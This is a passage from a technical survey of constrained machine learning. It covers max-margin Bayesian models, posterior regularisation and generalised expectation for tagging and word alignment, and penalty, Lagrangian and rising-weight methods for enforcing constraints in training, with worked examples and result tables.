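The multi-task results are stronger. In the Yeast and Scene data sets, an example can have several labels, and each label counts as a separate yes-or-no task. Yeast has 14 labels and 917 test examples, and Scene has 6 labels and 1,196. If most examples lack a given label, a classifier can be fairly accurate by always answering no, so macro-F1, the average of F1 over the labels, is a useful measure alongside accuracy.

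| Data set and measure | Best earlier Bayesian method | Two-stage | Joint (multi-task infinite latent SVM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeast, accuracy | 0.542 | 0.548 | 0.579 |
| Yeast, macro-F1 | 0.411 | 0.435 | 0.474 |
| Scene, accuracy | 0.791 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Scene, macro-F1 | 0.324 | 0.515 | 0.615 |

The joint method beat the two-stage method on every measure, by much more than the variation between random starts. For macro-F1 on Scene, the gap was 0.10 and the standard deviations were about 0.02. But these deviations come from five runs on the same data split, so they don't measure how much the results would change with different examples.

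Joint learning's share of the improvement over earlier Bayesian methods varied by data set. The two-stage method already achieved about four fifths of the gain in accuracy on Scene but only about a seventh on Yeast, with joint learning adding the rest.

In a third test, Zhu and colleagues predicted the exam scores of 15,362 students at 139 London schools, treating each school as a task. The joint method explained more of the variance in scores than the two-stage method and the published alternatives. They also tried giving the classifier the original measurements as well as the hidden features. This helped the joint method slightly and the two-stage method much more, which suggests that features learned without the scores had lost information needed to predict the scores. Results on the school data were stable for C between 0.3 and 1, and results on Yeast hardly depended on C.

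### What the comparisons isolate

The two-stage multi-task method is the joint algorithm stopped after one round. It infers the shared features without the labels, then trains an SVM for each task. The two methods therefore differ only in whether the classifier feeds back into the features, and the experiments are good evidence that this feedback helps.

None of the comparisons keeps the joint hinge loss but replaces the distribution over features and weights with a single best setting, so they don't show that a constrained posterior beats a penalised point estimate. Keeping a distribution probably also makes little difference to the classifier itself. The posterior over its weights has a variance of 1 in every direction, as in the prior, however many examples there are. Only the mean changes, and it adds half its squared length to the KL divergence, which is the same penalty that an SVM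 puts on its weights. Zhu and colleagues had already noted in a footnote to the MedLDA paper that, for linear models, the posterior mean can be found in the same way as a point estimate. Any advantage from keeping a distribution would have to come from the hidden features.

The experiments don't measure the value of expert knowledge either, because every constraint restates a training label that the two-stage SVM also used. An expert's rule would add information that isn't in the labels, but it might be wrong. Later work on logic rules addresses this problem.

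### What became of these models

The same approach soon produced models for predicting links in social networks and for recommendation. *Gibbs Max-margin Topic Models with Data Augmentation* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2013) changed the loss to make MedLDA easier to compute. The new version, Gibbs MedLDA, averages the hinge losses of the individual models, whereas the original takes the hinge loss of their average prediction. The new loss is never smaller than the original. In the earlier example, the scores of 2 and −0.4 have losses of 0 and 1.4, so the penalty is 0.7C instead of 0.2C.

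This change removes the search for multipliers. The penalty is now linear in q, so the solution is simply

q(M) ∝ p(M|D) exp(−C Σ max(0, 1 − y_n f(x_n; M)))

With C = 1, the two models' probabilities move from 0.5 each to about 0.80 and 0.20. Extra random variables give every step of the sampler a simple form, and the method doesn't need a mean-field assumption or an SVM solver. Zhu and colleagues report that Gibbs MedLDA was faster and more accurate than its competitors.

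The most serious criticism of these models is that the label helps to infer an example's hidden features during training but is unavailable when the model has to predict it. Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) make this criticism in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*. They show that, with single values for the model's global parameters and an averaged loss, MedLDA's objective amounts to maximum likelihood with each label counted C times.

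They illustrate the problem with 350 points on a line. Half have mixed labels, 100 lie in an interval where every label is positive, and 75 lie in an interval where every label is negative. A two-cluster model trained with repeated labels puts the positives in one cluster and the negatives in the other. This works perfectly when the labels are given, but the model's error rate is about 40% when it has to predict them from position alone, however often the labels are repeated. A different pair of clusters has an error rate of about 25%, which is roughly the best possible because no model can predict the mixed labels better than chance.

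This objection applies most closely to Gibbs MedLDA, which averages the loss. The infinite latent SVM uses the loss of the average prediction, so the equivalence isn't exact, but it does infer training features using a label term that is missing for test examples. It still performed better on test data than its two-stage version, so the mismatch may have reduced the benefit of joint learning but didn't cancel it.

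Hughes and colleagues propose a form of penalty-based training. It chooses a single set of parameters that explains the data well, with a weighted penalty for poor label predictions made from the data alone. They report better predictions than several earlier supervised topic models, with Gibbs MedLDA among the baselines. This comes closer to the missing comparison, but their method both replaces the distribution over parameters with a single set and changes how the model infers features, so the results can't show which change mattered. *Prediction-Constrained Topic Models for Antidepressant Recommendation* (2017) applied the same objective to choosing antidepressants.

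More recent work has returned to distributions over parameters, without the margins. *Predictive variational inference* (2024) chooses a distribution for how well it predicts, and can add a penalty on its KL divergence from the ordinary posterior. As the penalty weight grows, the chosen distribution approaches that posterior. RegBayes makes the same kind of trade-off through C, with larger values favouring prediction. Most of the 2024 experiments used a small, fixed penalty weight, so prediction had the most influence on the result and the posterior mainly stabilised it.

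## How are constraints placed on hidden labels rather than on parameters?

The infinite latent SVM keeps a distribution over its classifier weights as well as its hidden features. The earlier, simpler method of Ganchev and colleagues keeps a single setting of the parameters and a distribution over only the latent variables, such as the tagger's labels. The expert's rule constrains that distribution, and training then fits the parameters to it.

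### The objective

Write y for a complete labelling of the text D, and p(y|D,M) for the probability of that labelling under the tagger M. Let Q be the set of label distributions that satisfy the constraints. For the verb rule, Q contains every q(y) that gives each sentence at least one verb on average. Training looks for the M that maximises

L(M) − min KL(q(y) ‖ p(y|D,M)), with the minimum over all q in Q

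Here L(M) is the log-likelihood, log p(D|M), plus a term for the prior if there is one. The objective's other term measures how far the tagger's label distribution is from the nearest permitted one. A tagger scores badly if it makes the observed words improbable or if its labels would need a lot of correction. The modeller can also allow some slack in the constraints, and capping the slack gives the same range of solutions as penalising it.

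Suppose the expert's rules are so detailed that Q contains only one distribution, which puts all its probability on a single labelling y*. The KL divergence is then −log p(y*|D,M), and the objective becomes log p(D,y*|M). This is ordinary supervised learning with y* as the labels. Looser rules provide a level of supervision between that of a fully labelled text and an unlabelled one.

The method also works for models that predict labels from words without modelling the words themselves, such as conditional random fields, which score whole sequences of labels. For these models, L(M) includes only the labelled examples and the prior, so unlabelled text can affect the parameters only through the constraints. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2012) reached the same objective starting from maximum entropy estimation in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*.

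### Projecting the labels and refitting the parameters

The usual way to fit a model with latent variables is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring the labels with the parameters fixed and re-estimating the parameters from those labels. Ganchev and colleagues change only the label step:

1. Project. Compute the label distribution under the current tagger, then replace it with the closest distribution in Q.
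2. Refit. Treat the result as a set of soft labels and choose the M that maximises the average of log p(D,y|M) under q. For a hidden Markov model, this only requires counting how often each label and word occur together under q, and likewise each pair of neighbouring labels, then turning the counts into proportions.

In the sentence "Dogs bark", the current tagger gives "dogs" a 0.2 probability of being a verb and "bark" a 0.4 probability, so the expected number of verbs is 0.6, below the one that the rule requires. If we assume for simplicity that the two labels are independent, the projection, an exponential tilt, multiplies the odds of "verb" by the same factor at both positions. A factor of about 2.45 raises the probabilities to 0.38 and 0.62, which add up to one verb. In the refitting step, "bark" then counts as 0.62 of a verb instead of 0.40. The tagger becomes more likely to label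 "bark" as a verb everywhere in the text, including in sentences that already satisfied the rule.

The rule doesn't specify which word is the verb. Projection keeps the tagger's ranking of the candidates, so if the tagger had started with 0.4 for "dogs" and 0.2 for "bark", the same step would have left "dogs" as the more likely verb.

To see why the procedure makes progress, define

F(q,M) = L(M) − KL(q(y) ‖ p(y|D,M))

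Projection maximises F over q in Q with M fixed, and refitting maximises F over M with q fixed, so neither step can lower F. After each projection F equals the training objective, so the objective never falls from one round to the next. But training can stop at a local optimum. *Graph-Based Posterior Regularization for Semi-Supervised Structured Prediction* (He, Gillenwater and Taskar, 2013) notes that finding the best q and M together is NP-hard even for the simplest models, so no known efficient method always succeeds.

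The constraint holds for q but not necessarily for the tagger. If no setting of the parameters produces enough verbs, the gap between q and the tagger remains. Ganchev and colleagues say that on new text the trained model usually comes fairly close to satisfying the constraints if it has enough capacity. The verb rule is only their illustration, and their tagging experiments used the rule that each word should take only a few different labels.

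### Why the projection stays tractable

A sentence of 20 words with ten possible labels has 10^20 labellings, far too many to list. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of a labelling is a product of factors that each involve at most two neighbouring labels. The forward–backward algorithm uses this structure to compute the probability of every label at every position without listing every labelling. With n words and K labels, it takes about nK² steps, or 2,000 here.

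The number of verbs in a sentence is a sum over positions, with 1 for each verb and 0 for everything else. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the projected distribution is

q(y) ∝ Π p(y_i|y_{i−1}) p(x_i|y_i) exp(λ v_i)

where x_i is the word at position i, y_i is its label, and v_i is 1 if that label is a verb and 0 otherwise. This is the same chain with one factor adjusted at each position, and the same algorithm works on it. To find λ, the modeller needs only the expected number of verbs under q, which the algorithm supplies. Each sentence has its own λ, so the modeller can project one sentence at a time.

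In general, q keeps the structure of the model when the constraint feature is a sum of terms, each involving only labels that the model already links. A feature equal to 1 when a sentence has no verb, and 0 otherwise, could rule out verbless labellings, but it isn't a sum of such terms. A modeller could handle that rule by splitting every label into two versions, one for before the first verb and one for after it, but each further rule of this kind would double the number of labels again.

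He et al. extend the method to rules that are not linear in the averages, allowing any convex, differentiable penalty on the average labels. For example, they penalise a tagger that gives different average labels to words in similar contexts. They compute the projection by multiplying the current q by correction factors, which preserves its product form, instead of solving a dual problem.

### Penalising the model's own expectations

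Generalised expectation criteria put the cost directly on the model. McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, define such a criterion as a term in the training objective that scores the model's expectation of some chosen function. With a squared penalty, the objective is to maximise

L(M) − C ‖E_p[ψ] − b‖²

where p is the model's own label distribution p(y|D,M). This is penalty-based training with an expectation constraint. The corresponding form of posterior regularisation is

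L(M) − min over q of { KL(q ‖ p) + C ‖E_q[ψ] − b‖² }

Choosing q = p inside the braces gives back the generalised expectation penalty. The minimum can't be larger than that, so for the same C and b, posterior regularisation never penalises a model more heavily. The difference can be large. For "Dogs bark", suppose the penalty is C for each missing verb. The tagger's penalty under generalised expectation is 0.4C, which is 4 when C is 10. Under posterior regularisation, once C reaches about 0.90, q satisfies the rule exactly and the penalty stays at 0.18. Raising C further puts more pressure on the tagger only under generalised expectation.

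The direct penalty is harder to optimise. In a conditional random field, each model feature f has a weight. Raising that weight shifts probability towards labellings with more of f, which changes the average of ψ only to the extent that f and ψ vary together. The rate of change is their covariance:

E_p[fψ] − E_p[f] E_p[ψ]

The product fψ slows the computation because its two features can involve distant labels. The model feature might involve the labels at positions 3 and 4 while the constraint feature involves position 17, so the computation has to track combinations of labels that the chain normally handles separately. Bellare and colleagues give the time per word as proportional to K³ when the constraint concerns single labels and K⁴ when it concerns neighbouring pairs, compared with K² for posterior regularisation in either case. With 11 labels, those are 1,331, 14,641 and 121. Ganchev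 and colleagues say the product usually squares the running time, although they note that faster algorithms might be possible. Posterior regularisation avoids the product because projection needs only the average of ψ and refitting needs only the average of f. However, it has to repeat the inference while searching for λ, which uses up part of the time saved.

Bellare and colleagues compared the two methods without any labelled examples. In ten document-classification tests, the rules linked words to topics, such as "puck" to hockey. Posterior regularisation was significantly better in three tests and generalised expectation in two. They also divided apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and size, using 200 unlabelled advertisements and rules such as "the word 'call' indicates contact details". Generalised expectation labelled 66.6% of words correctly and posterior regularisation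 61.2%. The covariance may explain the gap, since it spreads a rule's effect to related features. Adding a rule that 90% of neighbouring words share a field raised posterior regularisation's accuracy to 68.1%. Posterior regularisation was fast enough to use this rule, which would have taken K⁴ time with generalised expectation.

Rules of this kind can also save an expert time. McCallum and colleagues give the example of an expert who expects at least 70% of documents containing "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball. They report that labelling words this way sometimes matched the accuracy of labelling whole documents in less than a tenth of the time. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, later reported that the approach improved on supervised training for maximum entropy classifiers and conditional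 random fields.

### From noisy measurements to a single labelling

According to a tutorial at the 2011 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, four groups had recently developed similar frameworks for this kind of knowledge. Ganchev and colleagues show how successive approximations lead from one framework to another, starting with the most fully Bayesian.

That starting point comes from Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*. They treat the expert's number b as a noisy measurement of ψ(y), the value of the feature under the true but unseen labelling. An ordinary label is also a measurement, so labels and general rules enter the model in the same way. If p(b|ψ(y)) describes the noise, the most probable parameters maximise

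L(M) + log E_p[p(b|ψ(y))]

The average runs over every labelling of the whole text. A measurement such as "90% of the uses of 'bedroom' describe size" connects all the sentences containing that word, so the calculation no longer splits into separate sentences and is usually intractable. The approximations are:

1. Generalised expectation. Replace the average of p(b|ψ(y)) with p(b|E_p[ψ]), the probability of the measurement given the average feature value. Gaussian noise then gives the squared penalty above.
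2. Posterior regularisation. Introduce q, apply the measurement to the average under q instead of the model's average, and add the KL divergence between q and the model.
3. Constraint-driven learning. Allow q to contain only one labelling.

Replacing the label counts with their averages is exact if the model is certain of the labelling, but otherwise it can hide a disagreement with the expert. Suppose an expert reports that a sentence has one verb, and the model gives equal probability to a labelling with no verbs and a labelling with two. Both labellings contradict the report, and the measurement model penalises them. But the average number of verbs is one, so neither generalised expectation nor posterior regularisation applies a penalty.

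Liang and colleagues use approximations that lead to the posterior regularisation objective. They also replace the distribution over parameters with a single value, and acknowledge that losing the uncertainty may be a weakness. Their method starts from a full Bayesian model but ends with the same kind of point estimate that Ganchev and colleagues use.

In tests on apartment advertisements, Liang and colleagues added 33 rules about individual words. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 71.4% with 10 labelled advertisements and from 81.5% to 82.5% with 100. Earlier results for constraint-driven learning and generalised expectation were higher with 10 (about 75%) but slightly lower with 100. The rules came from labelled data rather than from an expert. Liang and colleagues calculated the frequencies from all 100 labelled advertisements, even when training on only 10, so the larger gain partly reflects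 extra labelled data.

Their framework can also help decide what to ask an expert next. In part-of-speech tagging, asking about the words whose labels were most uncertain worked better than asking about random words. Asking about the most frequent words worked worse than choosing at random, probably because those questions lacked variety.

Constraint-driven learning came first historically. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, trained a hidden Markov model on a few labelled examples, used it to label 1,000 others, and refitted it to the result, repeating this five times. To label an example, they searched for the y with the highest value of

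log p(y|D,M) − C × (amount of violation)

This is the projection step when q must put all its probability on one labelling y, because KL(q‖p) is then −log p(y|D,M). One variant kept the best 50 labellings and weighted them equally. The method discards most of the model's uncertainty, and the user has to set the penalty by hand. But a rule doesn't have to decompose, because an approximate search can check candidate labellings against it.

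Chang and colleagues also found that soft rules worked better than hard ones. One of their rules for advertisements was that a field can end only at a punctuation mark or a new line, which is true of most advertisements but not all. With 100 labelled advertisements and ordinary supervised training, accuracy was 76.3% without the rules, 78.7% with hard rules and 80.6% with soft ones.

Bellare and colleagues report that their method, which keeps a full distribution over labels, beat constraint-driven learning by 3 to 6 percentage points at splitting citations into fields such as author and title. This isn't good evidence that keeping the distribution helped, because they also used a conditional random field with much richer features. With 300 labelled citations, that model reached 94.0% without any rules, well above the 88.2% they quote for constraint-driven learning. Their figures for constraint-driven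 learning also leave out its use of rules at test time. With those rules, it reached 77.8% from five labelled citations, while neither version of their method exceeded 75.6%.

### The word-alignment experiment

Ganchev and colleagues tested posterior regularisation on word alignment, the task of finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. They trained on 100,000 pairs of English and French sentences from Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament. The latent variable is the source word that each target word translates. The models trained without labelled alignments, although a small labelled set determined when training stopped.

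On this task, ordinary EM is known to give rare words too many translations, four or five each. A common source word appears in many sentences, so giving it an unusual translation in one lowers the likelihood of the others. But a rare word such as "schism" appears in few sentences, so EM can raise the likelihood by linking it to any nearby words that lack a good match. Words that occur fewer than five times make up 6.5% of the English text and 7.7% of the French.

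Two pieces of knowledge can correct this. About 98% of the unambiguous links in the hand-aligned sentences are one-to-one, so the first constraint limits each source word to at most one target word on average. The second requires a link to be equally probable whether the model translates from English to French or from French to English. Enforcing one-to-one links exactly would mean summing over all possible matchings, for which no efficient exact method is known, but enforcing them on average only requires counting links, and the count is a sum over individual links.

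The one-to-one constraint changed the parameters as well as the labels. The entropy of the translation probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, fell from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6 bits in both directions. This is roughly equivalent to going from four to six equally likely translations to one and a half. No single parameter controls whether links are one-to-one, but refitting produced a combination of translation probabilities that mostly gives such links.

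In *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010) extended the tests to six language pairs. They set each model to the same recall (the share of true links found) as IBM Model 4, a more complex standard model, and compared precision (the share of predicted links that were correct). On average, precision exceeded the unconstrained model's by 11% with the one-to-one constraint, 14% with the symmetry constraint and 10% with Model 4. The constraints improved precision by 20–30% on small English–French training sets and still by about 15% with a million sentence pairs. For rare words, precision rose by as much as 50 percentage points, while recall fell slightly.

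In a test with 10,000 sentence pairs, solving the symmetry projection more precisely increased training time from 14 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes, but it also raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 70% to 85%. Stopping the search for λ early would therefore have lost much of the benefit.

### Constraints in training, at decoding or both

Ganchev and colleagues tried each alignment constraint both in training and at decoding, when the final labels are chosen. Training with either constraint clearly improved on ordinary EM, and projecting again at decoding always helped further. Applying the one-to-one constraint only at decoding gave worse results than applying it only in training, presumably because the translation probabilities had already absorbed the rare-word errors. The symmetry constraint had more effect at decoding than in training.

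Chang and colleagues reported results for all four combinations in their citation experiments. Each row shows the percentage of words and punctuation marks that models labelled correctly when they also learned from 1,000 unlabelled citations.

| Labelled citations | No constraints | Training only | Decoding only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 63.6 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| 300 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |

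Even when the modeller also used constraints at decoding, adding them in training gained 3.5 points with five labelled citations, but only 0.2 with 300. Decoding constraints remained valuable because the hidden Markov model could not represent many of the rules, however much data it had.

Sometimes a constraint can be applied only during training. In another experiment, Ganchev and colleagues trained parsers for languages other than English by using the grammatical structure of English translations as a constraint. New sentences arrive without translations, so the constraint can't be applied at decoding and affects the output only through the parameters learned in training.

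Enforcing a rule that is only roughly true can also overcorrect the alignments. When Graça and colleagues applied the one-to-one constraint in both training and decoding, the share of one-to-one links for English and French rose from 78% to 97.3%, close to the 98.1% in the human alignments. For English and Portuguese, it rose from 84.7% to 95.8%, above the human figure of 90.8%. In one French example, the English word "met" corresponds to the two words "est ouverte", and the constraint removed the correct link.

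Better alignments did not always produce better translations. Graça and colleagues used the alignments in a full translation system and scored its output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The one-to-one constraint improved on the unconstrained model in all six translation directions, but by at most 0.3 points in four of them. The symmetry constraint, which had produced the more accurate alignments, lowered the score in two directions.

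## How does a penalty term encode a constraint, and where does it fail?

Penalty-based training does without the separate label distribution q that Ganchev and colleagues use. It charges the model directly for breaking the rule, as generalised expectation criteria do, and picks the M with the lowest value of

loss(M) + C v(M)

where v(M) measures the violation and C is the penalty weight. For a rule of the form ψ(M) ≤ b, modellers define v in two common ways. One is the excess over the bound, max(0, ψ(M) − b), which is zero for every model that satisfies the rule. The other is ψ(M) itself, which leaves the bound out of the objective. This sounds like a detail, but much of the argument about penalties depends on it.

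Gradient descent also needs a v that changes smoothly with the parameters, so a rule stated in words has to be converted first. Song and Lee (2024) describe two conversions in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*. The first replaces true and false with probabilities. Take the rule that any science fiction book is also fiction. If a classifier gives "science fiction" a probability of 0.7 and "fiction" only 0.4, one version of soft logic sets the violation to the difference, 0.3, and training then lowers the first probability and raises the second. The second conversion samples outputs from the model, checks each with a program and makes the failures less likely. It works for any rule a program can check, but the sampling takes longer and gives less information about which part of an output was wrong.

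### Squared and exact penalties

For the coin that landed heads three times in four flips, let the probability of heads, θ, be any number between 0 and 1. The loss is −3 log θ − log(1 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 0.75. The expert says that θ is at most 0.5, so the excess is e = max(0, θ − 0.5). The modeller can add either a linear (hinge-type) penalty, Ce, or a squared penalty, Ce²/2, to the loss. The table shows the θ that minimises the penalised loss in each case.

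| Penalty weight C | Linear penalty | Squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.614 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

At θ = 0.5, raising θ lowers the loss at a rate of 4. The linear penalty adds C for each unit of excess, so when C is at least 4, going past the bound cannot lower the penalised loss. The squared penalty grows at a rate of Ce, where e is the excess. This rate is close to zero just past the bound, so a small excess always lowers the penalised loss, and an excess of about 4/C remains when C is large. The 4 is the constraint's multiplier, which here applies to the loss instead of the KL divergence.

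An exact penalty gives the constrained solution at a finite weight. According to *A Globally Convergent Penalty-Based Gauss-Newton Algorithm with Applications* (2019), a linear penalty is exact under regularity conditions once its weight exceeds the largest multiplier. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains why such a penalty generally needs a kink at the solution. A smooth penalty has zero slope at the bound, so it can't balance a loss that is still falling there. Squared penalties reach the constrained solution only as the weight goes to infinity, a result that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives under mild conditions.

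Very large weights make the objective much steeper in the directions that the constraint restricts, so gradient descent has to take tiny steps and makes slow progress in the other directions. Linear penalties can work with smaller weights, but their gradient jumps at the kink. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) notes that smoothing the kink brings back a small violation. The threshold weight is also unknown in practice, because computing the multiplier it depends on means solving the constrained problem first.

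### Finding a weight by trial and error

A modeller usually trains with several penalty weights, measures the loss and the constraint violation each time, and narrows the range. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the example of a small network that classifies handwritten digits and may use at most 50% of its connections. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections in use, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then split the remaining range on each run. The search took seven full training runs for this one constraint and ended at a weight of 0.22, which left 50.5% of the connections in use, a result they accepted as close enough.

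Ramirez and colleagues point out that a weight has no meaning by itself. It converts units of violation into units of loss, so a value that suits one task or architecture may fail on another, and several constraints need several weights chosen together. They also write that overshooting the target reduces performance, but training accuracy stayed between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so this example shows the effort of searching for a weight but gives little evidence of the harm a bad one does.

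They also complain that penalties make teams less accountable. Lowering the penalty weight C can relax a requirement as much as loosening a stated bound, but it can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a bound has changed.

### When no weight gives the right answer

Sometimes the search can't succeed. Suppose training can produce three models, and the expert accepts a model that breaks a rule in up to half of its outputs. The penalty is C times the share of outputs that break the rule.

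| Model | Loss | Share breaking the rule | Penalised objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| M2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.5C |
| M3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

M2 is the best single choice, since M1 breaks the rule too often and M3 has a higher loss. But M2 beats M1 only when the penalty weight C is above 1.2, and beats M3 only when C is below 0.8. No weight meets both conditions, so training yields M1 when C is below 1 and M3 when it is above. This happens because minimising a weighted sum of loss and violation can reach only points on the lower edge of the smallest convex region containing the options. On a plot of loss against violation, the straight line from M1 to M3 passes through a loss of 0.5 at a violation of 0.5, and M2 lies above that line.

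Ramirez and colleagues prove a continuous version, in which the loss is cos x, the constraint is sin x ≤ b, and x ranges from 0 to π/2. The constrained solution is the x at which sin x equals b. For any C below 1, minimising the weighted sum gives π/2, which violates the constraint. For any C above 1, it gives 0, which more than satisfies the constraint but has the highest possible loss. Even setting C to the correct multiplier doesn't produce the constrained solution. If the loss and the constraint are both convex, the constrained solution does minimise the weighted sum at that multiplier.

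The failure disappears if the penalty applies only to the excess over the expert's tolerance. The excesses of the three models are 0.5, 0 and 0, so their objectives are 0.5C, 0.6 and 1, and any weight above 1.2 selects M2. In the continuous example with b = 0.5, a linear penalty on the excess gives the right answer for any weight above about 1.73. This threshold is about three times the multiplier of 0.58, so on non-convex problems the threshold can be well above the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues criticise the fixed weighted sum, which they say is common in deep learning, but explicitly exempt penalties on the excess.

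### Learning the weight during training

Lagrangian training replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier λ that training adjusts. It alternates between two updates:

1. Move the parameters a small step downhill on loss(M) + λ(ψ(M) − b).
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(ψ(M) − b)), where η is a step size.

The second update adjusts λ the same way Chamon and colleagues' sampler does. With η = 0, this is ordinary training with a fixed weight.

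Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalties with a Lagrangian method on 400 points from two equally common classes, with the constraint that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as Lagrangian step sizes. No penalty weight brought the average within one percentage point of the target, while 15 step sizes did. The Lagrangian runs that hit the target reached 84% accuracy. The penalty weight that came closest, 2.15, overshot to 75% and had an accuracy of 74%.

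The multiplier in the successful runs settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring weights on the grid. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. So the experiment shows that a step size is much easier to choose than a weight, because the step size affects how fast training approaches the target but not the target itself.

Plain Lagrangian training still never selects M2 in the three-model example. While λ is below 1, M1 has the lowest objective, and its violation pushes λ up. Once λ passes 1, M3 has the lowest objective, and because it satisfies the constraint with room to spare, λ falls again. Training therefore alternates between M1 and M3 indefinitely. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes both problems in neural networks, where training can move in and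 out of the permitted region and can miss some solutions.

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term. While the model violates the constraint, the objective is

loss(M) + λ(ψ(M) − b) + (C/2)(ψ(M) − b)²

and the penalty levels off once the model has enough room to spare. In the three-model example, set C to 4 and start with λ = 0. The objectives are 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so M1 wins, and its excess of 0.5 raises λ. With η = 0.5, λ becomes 0.25 and the objectives become about 0.63, 0.60 and 0.99. M2 now wins, and because it lies exactly on the bound, λ stops moving.

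The method also removes the violation that a squared penalty leaves. In the coin example, C stays at 20, and each round minimises the objective fully and then adds C times the excess to λ. The first three rounds give θ = 0.614, 0.548 and 0.521, approaching 0.5, while λ climbs towards 4. The multiplier term still pushes θ down near the bound, where the squared term's gradient is close to zero, so C can stay moderate.

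Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien restate the classical guarantee that, under regularity conditions, a large enough C makes every strict local solution of the constrained problem reachable. How large C must be depends on the solution, which the modeller doesn't know yet, and too large a C again makes the problem badly conditioned. Common schedules therefore raise C only when the violation isn't shrinking fast enough. PI control, a popular alternative, leaves out the squared term but slows the growth of λ when the violation is already falling. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods can produce exactly the same sequence of models for equality constraints and can settle at the same solutions for inequalities. The equivalence holds only if training takes one gradient step between updates of λ. In the cosine example, PI control found the correct answer at all eight bounds that Ramirez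 and colleagues tried, while undamped updates oscillated or stopped at an endpoint.

### Raising the weight on a schedule

A simpler remedy, which uses no multiplier, is to start with a low penalty weight and raise it steadily, continuing training from the current model after each increase. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence result for this method with squared penalties and stochastic gradient steps, provided that the weight goes to infinity and the solution at each weight becomes increasingly accurate.

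In the first experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits and also reconstruct each image from a code of 20 numbers, with an error of at most 0.01 per image. Training ran for 250 passes through the data, over which a weight that rises 1% per pass grows to about 12 times its initial size. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Penalty weight | Test accuracy | Test images within the limit | Training images within the limit |
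| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 10 | 97.7% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Fixed at 100 | 97.1% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| Fixed at 1,000 | 95.5% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| From 10, rising 1% | 97.3% | 53.4% | 51.9% |
| From 100, rising 1% | 96.5% | 73.8% | 77.7% |
| From 200, rising 1% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| From 1,000, rising 1% | 94.9% | 74.3% | 84.4% |

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that fixed weights are more delicate to tune than rising ones, and the table supports this. Increasing a fixed weight from 10 to 100 changes the share of test images within the limit by 51 points, while the same increase in the starting value of a rising weight changes it by 20. But the fixed weight of 1,000 satisfied more test constraints than any schedule they tried, and it was more accurate than the schedule that began at 1,000.

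The comparison also changes two things at once, the weight schedule and the error being penalised. The fixed penalty applies to all reconstruction error, whereas the rising penalty applies only to error above 0.01. This second difference probably explains the test results. The fixed weight of 1,000 reduced the average test error to 0.0067, compared with 0.0083 for the schedule that began at 1,000, and the larger margin below the limit would have kept more unseen images within it.

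These runs used linear penalties because squared ones had performed badly. With a starting weight of 100 and an increase of 1%, the linear penalty brought 77.7% of training images within the limit, compared with 11.5% for the squared penalty. Raising the starting weight to 10,000 brought the squared penalty only to 64.6%. Many of the remaining images were just over the limit, as we would expect if the penalty's gradient shrinks near the limit. The convergence proof doesn't cover the linear penalty.

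The second experiment hid 200-bit messages in chest X-rays. The standard method, HiDDeN, uses a fixed weight to balance message recovery against image distortion. Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the distortion term with a minimum image quality, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. They then ran a separate disease classifier on the marked images and measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With HiDDeN, scores for the 14 conditions fell by 0.036 to 0.200. With a 30-decibel minimum they fell by at most 0.023, and with 40 decibels by at most 0.002, although stricter minimums caused more errors in the recovered messages. An advantage of a quality threshold over a weight is that a radiologist can discuss it. However, the comparison used only one setting of HiDDeN's weights, so a heavier fixed penalty on distortion might also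 have protected the diagnoses.

A rising weight isn't always the best way to combine the two goals. Song and Lee compared fixed weights, steadily rising weights and a method that edits gradients on three language tasks. When a step that improves the main task would undo progress on the constraint, the gradient-editing method removes the conflicting part of the step. The versions that protected the constraint this way usually gave the best balance of performance and violation. Rising weights did well in some settings on one task, labelling the roles of words in a sentence, but Song and Lee couldn't explain why.

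### Penalising in training or enforcing at prediction time

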